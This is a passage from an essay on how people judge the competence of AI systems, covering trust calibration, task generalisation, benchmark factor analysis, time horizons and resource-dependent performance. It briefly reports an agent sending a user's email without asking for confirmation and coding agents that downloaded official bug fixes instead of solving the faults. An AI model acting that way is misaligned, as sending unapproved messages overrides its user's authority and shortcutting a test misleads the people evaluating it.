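| Similar | 50% | 69, 67 | 30%, 27% |
| Different | 80% | 63, 62 | 24%, 23% |
| Different | 50% | 56, 58 | 13%, 18% |

Participants noticed accuracy, rating the better source in each pair higher. But in both experiments, they judged a politically like-minded source that was guessing to be more competent than an accurate source with different politics. They also consulted the guessing source more often, though this difference was statistically significant only in the first experiment. Marks and colleagues found that political agreement had a smaller effect on people's choices once they accounted for the competence ratings, which suggests that it influenced those choices partly through this false belief about competence.

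A participant who kept count could have avoided the error. With a uniform prior, the estimated success rate is 0.77 for 16 correct answers out of 20 and 0.50 for ten out of 20. But keeping four such counts while answering political questions is hard, and people with a written record might do better. The selection of participants may also have enlarged the effect. Only those who could reliably tell which sources were more similar to them went on to the second stage, and this requirement excluded over a third of the people who had finished the first. Participants did not have to pass a similar test on the sources' accuracy.

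Agreement can distort judgements within a single domain too. Marks and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people valued financial assets and watched others do the same. Participants gave the others considerable credit for correct judgements they agreed with, but hardly any for correct judgements they had disagreed with.

### Experts outside their field

Experts can also extend their own competence too far, by passing judgement in fields where they lack the competence to judge well. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls this *epistemic trespassing*. One example is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later recommended large doses of vitamin C against colds and cancer. The public can then add a halo effect by treating the prize as evidence for his medical claims.

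Experts can reasonably judge questions outside their field to the extent that those questions require skills and knowledge they already have. A statistician who has never treated a patient can properly object that a drug trial was too small, because the calculation is the same in medicine as elsewhere. But skill in statistics does little to answer the clinical question of whether the side effects are tolerable. The statistician's confidence is a poor guide to which questions they can judge, since an outsider may not know enough to notice what they are missing. Better evidence would be a record of sound judgements in the new field, or the agreement of people who work in it.

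### Calibration, resolution and specificity

In 2004 the engineering psychologists John Lee and Katrina See proposed terms for how well people's trust in a machine reflects what it can do. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) explain them in a review of research on trust in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*. *Calibration* is how closely a person's trust matches the system's actual capabilities, though the word more often describes how well stated confidence matches the actual rate of success. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when capability changes. *Specificity* is how far trust depends on the particular system and situation.

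Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time about grammar and 30% of the time about travel plans, and a user expects it to be right 60% of the time about each. Her trust is well calibrated on average, but it has no specificity. She will check grammar unnecessarily, which Lee and See would count as disuse, and rely on bad travel plans, which they would count as misuse. If an update raises the assistant's accuracy on travel plans to 80% and her expectation rises by only five points, her trust also has low resolution.

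To detect a lack of specificity in people's trust, researchers have to ask about one task at a time and know how well the system does at each. A general question such as "How much do you trust this assistant?" cannot reveal it.

### Trust in a robot

Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, measured trust separately for each task. They showed 32 people a household robot, which either moved objects or found its way around a room, and a simulated self-driving car, which either parked or drove through traffic. Participants first sorted the tasks as easy or difficult. They then watched the machine succeed twice or fail twice at tasks of one kind and difficulty. Before and after, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it to do each of three other tasks.

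Participants' trust spread mainly to similar tasks. For the household robot, trust in a task of the kind they had watched differed by 0.28 points from trust in the watched task, while trust in a task of the other kind differed by 1.78 points. People who had seen the robot pick up a bottle trusted it with a can, and one explained that the two have similar shapes. Ratings for tasks of the other kind also changed, but by less.

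The difficulty of the tasks also affected trust. People who saw the machine succeed at a difficult task trusted it with easier ones, but success at an easy task did less to make them trust it with difficult ones. Failures seemed to lower trust more for difficult tasks than for easy ones, although this result was not statistically significant.

Participants also filled in a standard questionnaire about their trust in the robot as a whole. Their scores correlated at .93 to .94 with trust in tasks of the same kind and difficulty as those they had watched, but only at .5 to .6 with trust in tasks of the other kind. People's ratings of their overall trust in a robot seem to reflect largely what they have seen it do.

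Soh and colleagues therefore model trust as a function that gives every task its own value between 0 and 1. Each task has a position in what they call a psychological task space, which they calculate from the words that describe it. In one version of the model, the similarity of two tasks *x* and *x*′ is

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−(*x* − *x*′)ᵀ **M** (*x* − *x*′)).

Here *x* and *x*′ are lists of numbers that describe the tasks, and **M** is a table of weights, learned from people's ratings, that sets how much each difference between tasks matters. The exponent is minus the weighted squared distance between the tasks, so a distance of 0 gives a similarity of 1, a distance of 1 gives 0.37 and a distance of 2 gives 0.02. After each success or failure, the model uses Bayes' rule to revise trust in every task, most of all in the tasks closest to the one observed.

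This similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why success at a difficult task raises trust in an easy one more than the reverse. Soh and colleagues account for this by starting trust lower for tasks that people expect to be difficult, so a success elsewhere has to raise it further. They also built a second model, in which a neural network learns from data how trust changes, and a third that combines the two. All three predicted people's ratings better than earlier models that used one trust value for the whole robot, including ratings for tasks and by people not in the training data.

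The similarity in this model describes how people generalise, but a trustor who estimates success from similar tasks needs to know how well success at one task predicts success at the other. Soh and colleagues could not test whether people's generalisations matched this, because they had programmed the successes and failures in advance. Their participants' trust was fairly specific, but the experiment could not show whether it was well calibrated. The experiment also covered only short, harmless demonstrations, and the participants were 24 years old on average.

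### Predicting a language model from one answer

Researchers can compare what people expect of a language model with what it does. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 of these predictions, using questions from 79 tests in subjects such as law, chemistry, arithmetic and logic.

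For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. To find pairs that did change people's minds, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model called BERT on the answers so far and used its predictions to choose later pairs. Given two new pairs, one that had changed people's minds and one that hadn't, BERT identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple program given only whether the first answer was right. People therefore generalise in a fairly regular way.

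This pattern partly resembles that of trust in robots. BERT predicts that a correct answer to an easy question about colours hardly affects people's expectations for a difficult chemistry question, but that a wrong answer lowers them. People are generally more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average predicted probabilities of 0.46 and 0.32 respectively.

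Carrying judgements of competence from one domain into another can mislead people about where to use a model. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is better, but a user who has seen it solve a multivariable calculus problem will probably trust it with all three subjects. If each subject makes up a third of the work, the second model gets 67% right, while the first gets everything right because its user gives it only arithmetic.

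To test whether this happens with real models, they compared the answers of eight models with the expectations that people would have had after seeing one earlier answer. They estimated these expectations with BERT and scored each prediction as

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *y* is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, and *b* is the expected chance of a correct answer. The number *α* sets how much it matters to have doubted an answer that turned out wrong. A value of 1 suits a user who relies on the model whenever success seems more likely than failure, and a value of 99 suits one who wants to be 99% sure. They then rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1.

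| Model | Score at 50% threshold | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered a lot. Vafa and colleagues attribute this to people's false confidence in large models. Because GPT-4 answers more questions correctly, people see it succeed more often, which raises their expectations even for questions it gets wrong.

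But the reversal is small. At the 99% threshold, almost all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is close to the average doubt people would have had about those answers. People would have given both Alpaca and GPT-4 somewhat more than a 60% chance of being right on questions the models then got wrong, with only a slightly higher figure for GPT-4. The score also averages people's expectations and does not simulate anyone who refuses to use a model below 99% certainty. At the 50% threshold, someone who always answered "50%" would score 0.5. GPT-4's 0.569 is not much better, though a person who is rightly unsure also gets a low score on this measure.

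All eight models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Participants judged an unnamed model from a single answer, whereas regular users see hundreds. Vafa and colleagues expect that people may generalise differently as they learn more about what language models can do.

### From one task to the next

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied what happens when people use one assistant for several kinds of task. Their 240 participants checked grammar, planned a day's travel and answered questions about pictures, in random order and ten times each. Each time, they could answer themselves or delegate to the assistant, and then they saw the correct answer. The researchers had scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants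 repeatedly estimated how likely it was to get the next answer right.

Participants carried part of their estimate from one task into the next. For every ten points higher a participant's estimate was at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was three to four points higher. Someone who finished the picture task with an estimate of 85 would start the grammar task nine to twelve points higher than someone who finished travel planning with an estimate of 55, although the assistant was equally bad at grammar for both.

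Participants then corrected their estimates slowly. Biswas and colleagues had asked them in advance what they would believe after one correct or one wrong answer, which shows how firm their initial belief was. Suppose someone gives the assistant a 70% chance of answering correctly and says this would rise to 73% after a correct answer or fall to 63% after a wrong one. By Bayes' rule, this person is reasoning as if they had already seen nine answers. On average, participants' actual changes were only about half as large as they should have been by this calculation, so after a first wrong answer this person would move from 70% to about 66 or 67%.

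If assistants that are good at one task tend to be good at others, success with pictures is some evidence of skill at grammar, and Biswas and colleagues are too strict in treating any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational. The experimenters had fixed the assistant's accuracy so that this inference would fail, but the participants could not have known that. The participants' slow correction is harder to defend, because they revised their judgements less than their own earlier answers implied they should.

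People also carry judgements from one system to another. Biswas and colleagues describe a study by Richardson and others that found a "one bad apple" effect, in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

### Students and a general-purpose agent

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, July 2026) seems at first to contradict the finding that expectations persist. The researchers gave 20 computer science students five everyday jobs to delegate to OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each job, the students rated from 1 to 5 how successful the agent had been, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

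| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which files to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people adjust their trust to the task rather than holding one level of trust for the agent. The email was the exception among the five jobs, and all 20 students objected that the agent had sent it without asking them to confirm. One student who had told the agent to send the email still thought it should have waited for a review. The final check of the files had higher stakes, but the students could verify the result before acting on it, and they trusted the agent with it about as much as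 with the schedule.

Much of this concerns authorisation rather than competence. A student can think the agent writes good emails and still want to decide when they are sent. The email task also had the lowest rating for success, so the lower trust may partly reflect a poorer result. Trust stayed between 3.80 and 3.95 in the other four tasks, which require quite different abilities. This could mean that the students had formed a general view of the agent's competence, or that the agent had done all four tasks well. The researchers did not compare trust with an independent measure of success, and every student did the tasks in the same order.

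Pochampally and colleagues suggest that their result could fit with that of Biswas and colleagues because people may carry a general sense of an agent's competence from task to task, while their wish for control depends on what the agent is about to do. They also cite the earlier experiment as a sign that first experiences disproportionately influence later delegation. But that experiment measured only the influence of each task on the next, which supports a weaker claim. If a first task affects a third only through the second, ten extra points after the first would add at most about 1.6 points at the start of the third.

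### Too much, too little or along the wrong lines?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in 2023 that our "models for generalizing from a performance to a competence don't apply to AI systems". *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) quotes him and agrees that people's ability to judge one another's competence does not carry over directly to machines. When a person solves a problem in multivariable calculus, an observer can infer that they know simpler calculus, because people nearly always learn that first. A machine's abilities need not depend on one another in this way.

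Brooks was giving an opinion, but some of the failures that Vafa and colleagues collected fit it well. People who saw Llama-2 (70B) calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do plain arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. In another case, it correctly tracked which football player was in which position, then failed at an almost identical problem. If a person had done the first task in either case, it would have been sensible to expect them to manage the second. Vafa and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how often such inferences fail.

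A human-like manner may encourage people to treat a machine as they would a person. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people use a financial adviser program with various human-like designs. The more human it seemed, the more people trusted it, and this trust made its advice seem less risky, even though a friendly manner is poor evidence of skill at investing. This pattern held for participants who knew little about finance, but among those who knew a lot, a more human impression went with a greater sense of risk.

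Whether people generalise too much depends on how strongly success at one task predicts success at another, and only some of these experiments show this. Participants in Marks and colleagues' study clearly generalised too much, since political agreement was unrelated to skill at sorting shapes. Users in Biswas and colleagues' experiment may have generalised a reasonable amount to each new task, but they learned too little from what they then saw. People who ignored one answer when predicting another may have been right to do so if the questions were unrelated.

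The evidence on language models mainly suggests that people generalise from success at one task to the wrong other tasks. They expect a model that succeeds at a difficult task to succeed at easier ones and at tasks that look similar, as a person usually would. General caution would not correct this, because users would also stop relying on the model where it is dependable. They would need to know which tasks the model tends to succeed or fail at together, and they cannot learn that from one impressive answer.

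## Is the competence of AI systems specific to a domain?

The evidence on whether a language model's competence is general or varies by task seems contradictory. In comparisons of many models on many tests, the models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, as if each had a single level of competence. But researchers who look closely at one model, or at a few of the best, find large differences from task to task.

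### One score from many tests

Psychologists inferred general mental ability in people from the correlations between their test scores, and researchers have applied the same method, factor analysis, to language models. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescale each column to have a variance of one. They then look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations between columns. A single factor would explain all the variation in scores if the models had the same ranking and relative gaps on every test, but little of it if scores on different tests were uncorrelated.

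*AGC-Bench* (2026) studied creativity in 83 models across six domains of creative work. Each domain is one column in the data, so the total variance is six. The first factor accounts for 4.89 of this, or 81.5%. In tables of random numbers, the first factor reached 1.53 or more about one time in 20.

Early analyses disagreed about how many factors explain language models' test results. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension correlated at .51 with reasoning and .43 with language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, attributed 65.6% of the variation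 in 12 tests to one general factor. That factor alone fitted their data poorly, so they added a second, weaker one for knowledge, reading and writing. Ruan and colleagues estimated a few hidden capabilities in a similar way and related them to the computing power used in training.

Later studies with more models mostly support a single dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten widely used tests. The percentages from these studies are all high, but they are not strictly comparable because the tests and methods differed.

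Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind it. (A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems.) It gives every AI model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D* on the same scale. In simplified form, the expected score is

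1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should then score 27%, one with 150 should score 50%, and one with 160 should score 73%.

A computer program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together. Two models can therefore get comparable values even if they were not run on the same tests, as long as the scores of other models link those tests. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixed it by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150. The best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, according to a chart of Epoch's data by Globaia.

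A single score is a reasonable summary because most benchmarks rank the models in much the same order. When Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs, the median rank correlation was .73. But Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own domain.

### After the first dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains once this general score is removed. It uses principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis, to find the weighted sums of test scores that capture the most variation. The first component captures about half of the variation and gives positive weight to every benchmark listed, from science questions to programming.

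The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. It gave positive weight to tests in which a model acts over many steps, such as doing office work or operating a computer, and negative weight to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness".

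Epoch has since measured the same pattern with separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude scored above their general ECI in software engineering and below it in mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the two scores were within one point of each other for two recent models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

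Epoch offers two possible explanations for the large first component. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success at tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and need separate work, but developers pay to improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would rise together in both worlds.

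The same ambiguity arises with people, whose abilities can correlate even if training one does not improve another. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, but notes that such training might still generalise widely.

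*AGC-Bench* also provides evidence against treating all general factors as one ability. It removed the part of the creativity scores that a measure of abstract reasoning could predict, and a single factor still explained 76.8% of the remaining variation. Creativity may therefore be partly separate from reasoning, or the reasoning measure may have captured general ability too imperfectly to remove all of it.

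For a trustor, the two worlds differ most when a task is unusual. A high ECI is good evidence in the deep world that a model can do a task nobody trained it for, but in the contingent world it is good evidence only for the kinds of task developers have worked on. Epoch suggests testing which world we are in with a benchmark of something unusual, but outsiders don't know what was in the models' training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for the models.

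### How long a task can a model complete?

The main evidence that AI competence is uneven comes from comparing a model's performance in different domains. Percentage scores are unsuitable for this, because scoring 60% on an easy test may take less ability than scoring 30% on a hard one. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, uses the time a task takes human professionals as a common measure. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes in half of its attempts.

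To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If *h* is the horizon and *t* the time a person needs, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

The number *β* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and is about 0.6 on METR's own tasks. At that value, a model with a horizon of one hour would succeed at about 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself takes, which may be minutes.

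METR's original tasks all came from software engineering and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks. In programming, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. In operating a computer through its screen or browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, a few minutes at most, and were growing at a similar rate about two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software was doubling more slowly, about every 20 months.

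Some of these estimates are rough. Where METR had only a model's overall score on a benchmark, it assumed a *β* of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. It considers the result from any single benchmark fairly noisy. The gap in computer use may have had a narrow cause, since the creators of one of the two benchmarks traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. But models also did badly on the other benchmark, which lets them read the page's code instead of looking at the screen.

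The size of the gap is out of date. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was the best yet at using computers. But METR still calls AI capabilities uneven, or "jagged", relative to people's. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

A difference between two horizons reflects the unevenness of human abilities as well as the model's. The computer tasks in one of these benchmarks take a person about 112 seconds, according to Epoch AI, partly because people are very practised at using a mouse. If people were slower at it, the models' horizons would be longer without any change in the models. By contrast, models can find a fact within minutes in texts that would take most people days to read.

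A time horizon makes no sense for some tasks, because the time a task takes a human hardly predicts whether a model will succeed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If this trend continued, its success rate would not fall to 50% until videos were longer than 1,000 minutes. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add steps to the task the way a longer programming job does. It also found that the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

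### Leading models change places

Even the strongest models rank differently on different tests. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The figures come from OpenAI's announcement, as reported by noze's *GPT-6 Astra* and Vellum, and from independent tests by the company Artificial Analysis (2026).

| Test | Where the scores come from | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
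| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very difficult mathematics) | OpenAI's announcement, on a test that Epoch AI runs | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions in many subjects) | OpenAI's announcement | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work on a computer's command line) | Artificial Analysis | 59% | 52% |
| Coding Agent Index | Artificial Analysis index, in OpenAI's announcement | 67.0 | 67.2 |
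| Intelligence Index 4.1.1 (a combination of several tests) | Artificial Analysis index, in OpenAI's announcement | 61.2 | 65.7 |

Astra leads by ten points in mathematics but trails by eight on Humanity's Last Exam. Two older Anthropic models also beat it on that exam. OpenAI published that result itself and had no reason to exaggerate it. Some of the differences may come from the harness, the software around a model, rather than the model. The gap of 0.2 on the coding index is too small to mean anything.

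Newer models can also be worse than their predecessors at particular tasks. Artificial Analysis found Astra 19 points ahead of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Terminal-Bench 4.0. But on GDPval-AA, a set of realistic professional tasks, Astra's rating was about 45 Elo points lower. Under the usual Elo formula, judges would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. On another test of office work, Astra's analysis was better than Sol's, but it presented its results less well. A firm that wants a well-presented report might therefore be better off with Sol, although Astra is stronger on most tests.

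### How both findings can hold

Both findings can be true, partly because correlations depend on which models researchers compare. A small model from 2023 will do worse than a leading model from 2026 on almost any test, whatever their strengths. The imaginary scores below show how strongly such differences affect the correlation.

| Model | Year | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 10 | 20 |
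| B | 2023 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 2023 | 30 | 30 |
| D | 2026 | 70 | 90 |
| E | 2026 | 80 | 70 |
| F | 2026 | 90 | 80 |

Across all six models, scores in mathematics and programming correlate at .93, and a single dimension accounts for about 97% of the variation. Among the three models from 2026, the correlation is −.50, and the best at programming is the worst at mathematics. A general score is enough to choose between C and F, but the choice among D, E and F depends on the task.

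Real benchmark data have the same problem. Epoch AI cautions that tests covering many years of models will show higher correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. METR's horizons, for example, cover models from 2019 to 2025. The correlation of .73 therefore overstates how well one test predicts another among the models a customer would consider today.

Factor analysis also does not detect weaknesses that all models share. If every model scored exactly 60 points lower at reading clocks than at mathematics, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly and one factor would explain all the variation, because rescaling each set removes the difference between their averages. Epoch's separate indices have the same limitation. Epoch scales them to match the general ECI, so they can show that Claude is better at programming than other models with the same ECI, but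 not whether models in general are better at programming than at mathematics.

A single capability could produce a jagged record if some tasks are harder for every model than people expect. Zhou and colleagues' research group overlooks this when it objects to factor analysis in an article by the ADeLe Team. The group says it is inconsistent to hold both that models are jagged and that they have only one to three underlying capabilities. Its other objection is stronger. Factor analysis cannot detect a capability that all current models have, or that all of them lack, because such a capability causes no differences between them. The number of factors can therefore change whenever a new generation of models appears. Human abilities have a much more stable structure, which is one reason the method has worked better for people.

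### Matching tasks with abilities

A trustor who has already chosen a model wants to know which tasks it can do, and correlations between models don't show this. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, a method that uses the results of one model at a time. ADeLe rates each question by its demands and each model by how much of each demand it can meet.

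They wrote 18 scales that run from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover knowledge of broad fields, such as the natural sciences. The last two are *volume*, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer the question, and *atypicality*, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet. They separately recorded how hard the answer is to guess.

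GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of .86 with ratings that five people had agreed on. The ratings showed that some benchmarks also test abilities they were not meant to measure. A civil service examination meant to measure logical reasoning also demanded considerable ability on most of the other scales, so a model could fail it without being bad at logic.

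Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on one scale using only questions that place no higher demand on any other scale. They plot the model's success rate against the demand, and the ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. This is much like a time horizon, with rated demands instead of human working time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and correctly answered 62% of the questions used to measure it. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3.

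The 18 abilities form a profile that a trustor can compare with a task. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low, and its surplus on the third cannot make up for that. Leeftink and colleagues' thresholds work the same way, but Zhou and colleagues take the requirements from written scales and the abilities from test results.

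The profiles of 15 models suggest that knowledge and reasoning depend on different things. Larger models scored higher on the knowledge scales. Models trained to work through a problem step by step before answering scored higher on logic, quantities, identifying relevant information and understanding other people's beliefs. The finding about beliefs rests on only about 300 questions. A small model with this training can therefore be better at logic than a larger model without it, while knowing less.

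### Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the demand ratings predict which questions a model will get right. For each model, they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the ratings and the model's results. They compared it with two programs that predicted from the wording of the questions. One was a language model trained for the task, and the other used the average of numerical codes for the words.

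They measured success by AUROC, which is the chance that the program gives a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives .5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows averages across the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Specially trained language model | Average word codes |
|---|---|---|---|
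| New questions from familiar tasks | .839 | .840 | .805 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | .810 | .788 | .740 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | .747 | .692 | .480 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the specially trained language model, though they took much less computing to use. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the program with the ratings still ranked about three out of four pairs correctly, while the program with word codes did no better than guessing. The wording of a question seems to be a good guide to its difficulty only within a familiar set.

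The stated probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, differing by about one percentage point on average for familiar tasks and four for unfamiliar benchmarks. This accuracy matters to a trustor deciding whether a 90% chance of success is enough.

Predictions worsened faster for reasoning models. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the AUROC was .83 for GPT-4o but between .68 and .73 for the reasoning models, including .71 for o1. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because their collection contained too few questions hard enough for these models. All 15 models and most of the benchmarks are now old, so the figures may not hold for a model like Astra. The questions also consist only of text and have short answers that a program can mark, unlike much of the work people now delegate to AI agents.

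Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the research, states that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. The corresponding figure in the paper appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of .88, which is for familiar tasks; for unfamiliar tasks it was .85. AUROC also differs from accuracy. o1 answered 84% of all the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have been 84% accurate but would have had an AUROC of only .5.

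### Do human domains fit AI systems?

People's areas of competence depend on what they study and practise. Language models learn from texts on nearly every subject and then receive further training on tasks their developers select, so there is no strong reason to expect their strengths to follow the same boundaries.

Epoch sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation between benchmarks was .79 within a category and .68 between categories, which suggests that subject makes only a modest difference to how closely scores correlate. If these categories were real domains for models, the gap should be larger. But the models vary widely in strength, which inflates both figures and may hide a bigger gap among models of similar strength.

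The order in which people learn things is an even worse guide to what AI systems can do. Models can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but "still can't reliably tell time", according to Stanford researchers quoted by VentureBeat in 2026. People learn to read a clock long before they can solve olympiad problems.

A model's competence can vary within a single school subject or job, for example between typical and atypical questions. A model may have memorised the answer to a common question and fail at a rare one that needs the same skill. noze reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting security flaws in software, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or the model may have met the older ones in training. Either way, the perfect score on the first test was poor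 evidence of how the model would do on the second, although a person would describe both as the same job.

The length of a task is another such boundary, because small risks of error add up. Zhou and colleagues treat a question with ten simple additions as higher in volume, not as requiring more mathematical ability. They could predict success nearly as well with six of their scales as with all of them, so a trustor may need only a short list of demands to divide tasks more usefully than by subject.

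Subject labels are still somewhat useful for judging a model's competence. Claude has kept its advantage in software engineering through most generations, and medicine requires different knowledge from history, for a model as well as for a person. But a model that writes good software may not be able to do everything a good software engineer can, such as present the results clearly to a client.

The boundaries of an AI system's competence can also change from one model to the next. People can expect next year's electricians to have roughly the same strengths as this year's, because their training changes slowly. But Claude's weakness in mathematics had almost disappeared by Opus 4.6, and Astra became worse than Sol at presenting its work while improving in other areas. A firm that has learned which abilities go together in one model therefore has to test this again when it switches to another,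 even if the new model has a higher general score.

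## How much of an AI system's performance comes from its resources?

A firm can also change a model's results by changing the resources it gives the model. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with one harness and 99.9% on the same games with another. The harnesses differed mainly in how much of its own earlier work the model could still use.

### The model and the system built on it

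A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that training has fixed. On its own it can only respond to input. To repair a program or book a flight, it needs a harness that carries out the commands it writes and shows it the results. The AI system that a trustor relies on consists of the model, the harness and everything else the model and harness can use.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, lists the model's resources unusually fully for a test of mathematical research. The model could use a command line, a text editor, several mathematical programs and an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers. The harness let it save notes, keep a to-do list and delegate work to helper agents. It had no internet connection, and each attempt was limited to $300 and 72 hours. Systems used in business may also hold credentials, such as a bank account password. The password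 is a resource, but having it does not mean that the owner has authorised every payment it makes possible.

For practical purposes, something is a resource if the operator can add or remove it without changing the model's parameters. Tools, time and money clearly qualify. Reasoning is a mixed case, because training gives a model the ability to work through a problem before answering, but the user often chooses how much of this work the model does. Context, the text a model can take into account at once, is also mixed, because the model's design sets the maximum amount and the harness determines which text is included.

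Retrieved documents are resources, even though they can make a model look knowledgeable. A model that answers a tax question from a page it has just found needs the skill to find and apply the page, but not the knowledge on it. Retrieval can replace the ability that a test is meant to measure. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, gave coding agents faults that developers had already repaired. In early runs with web access, agents built on DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official repair in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access. Someone who only wants the fault repaired may be happy with the download, but it is poor evidence that the agent could repair a new fault.

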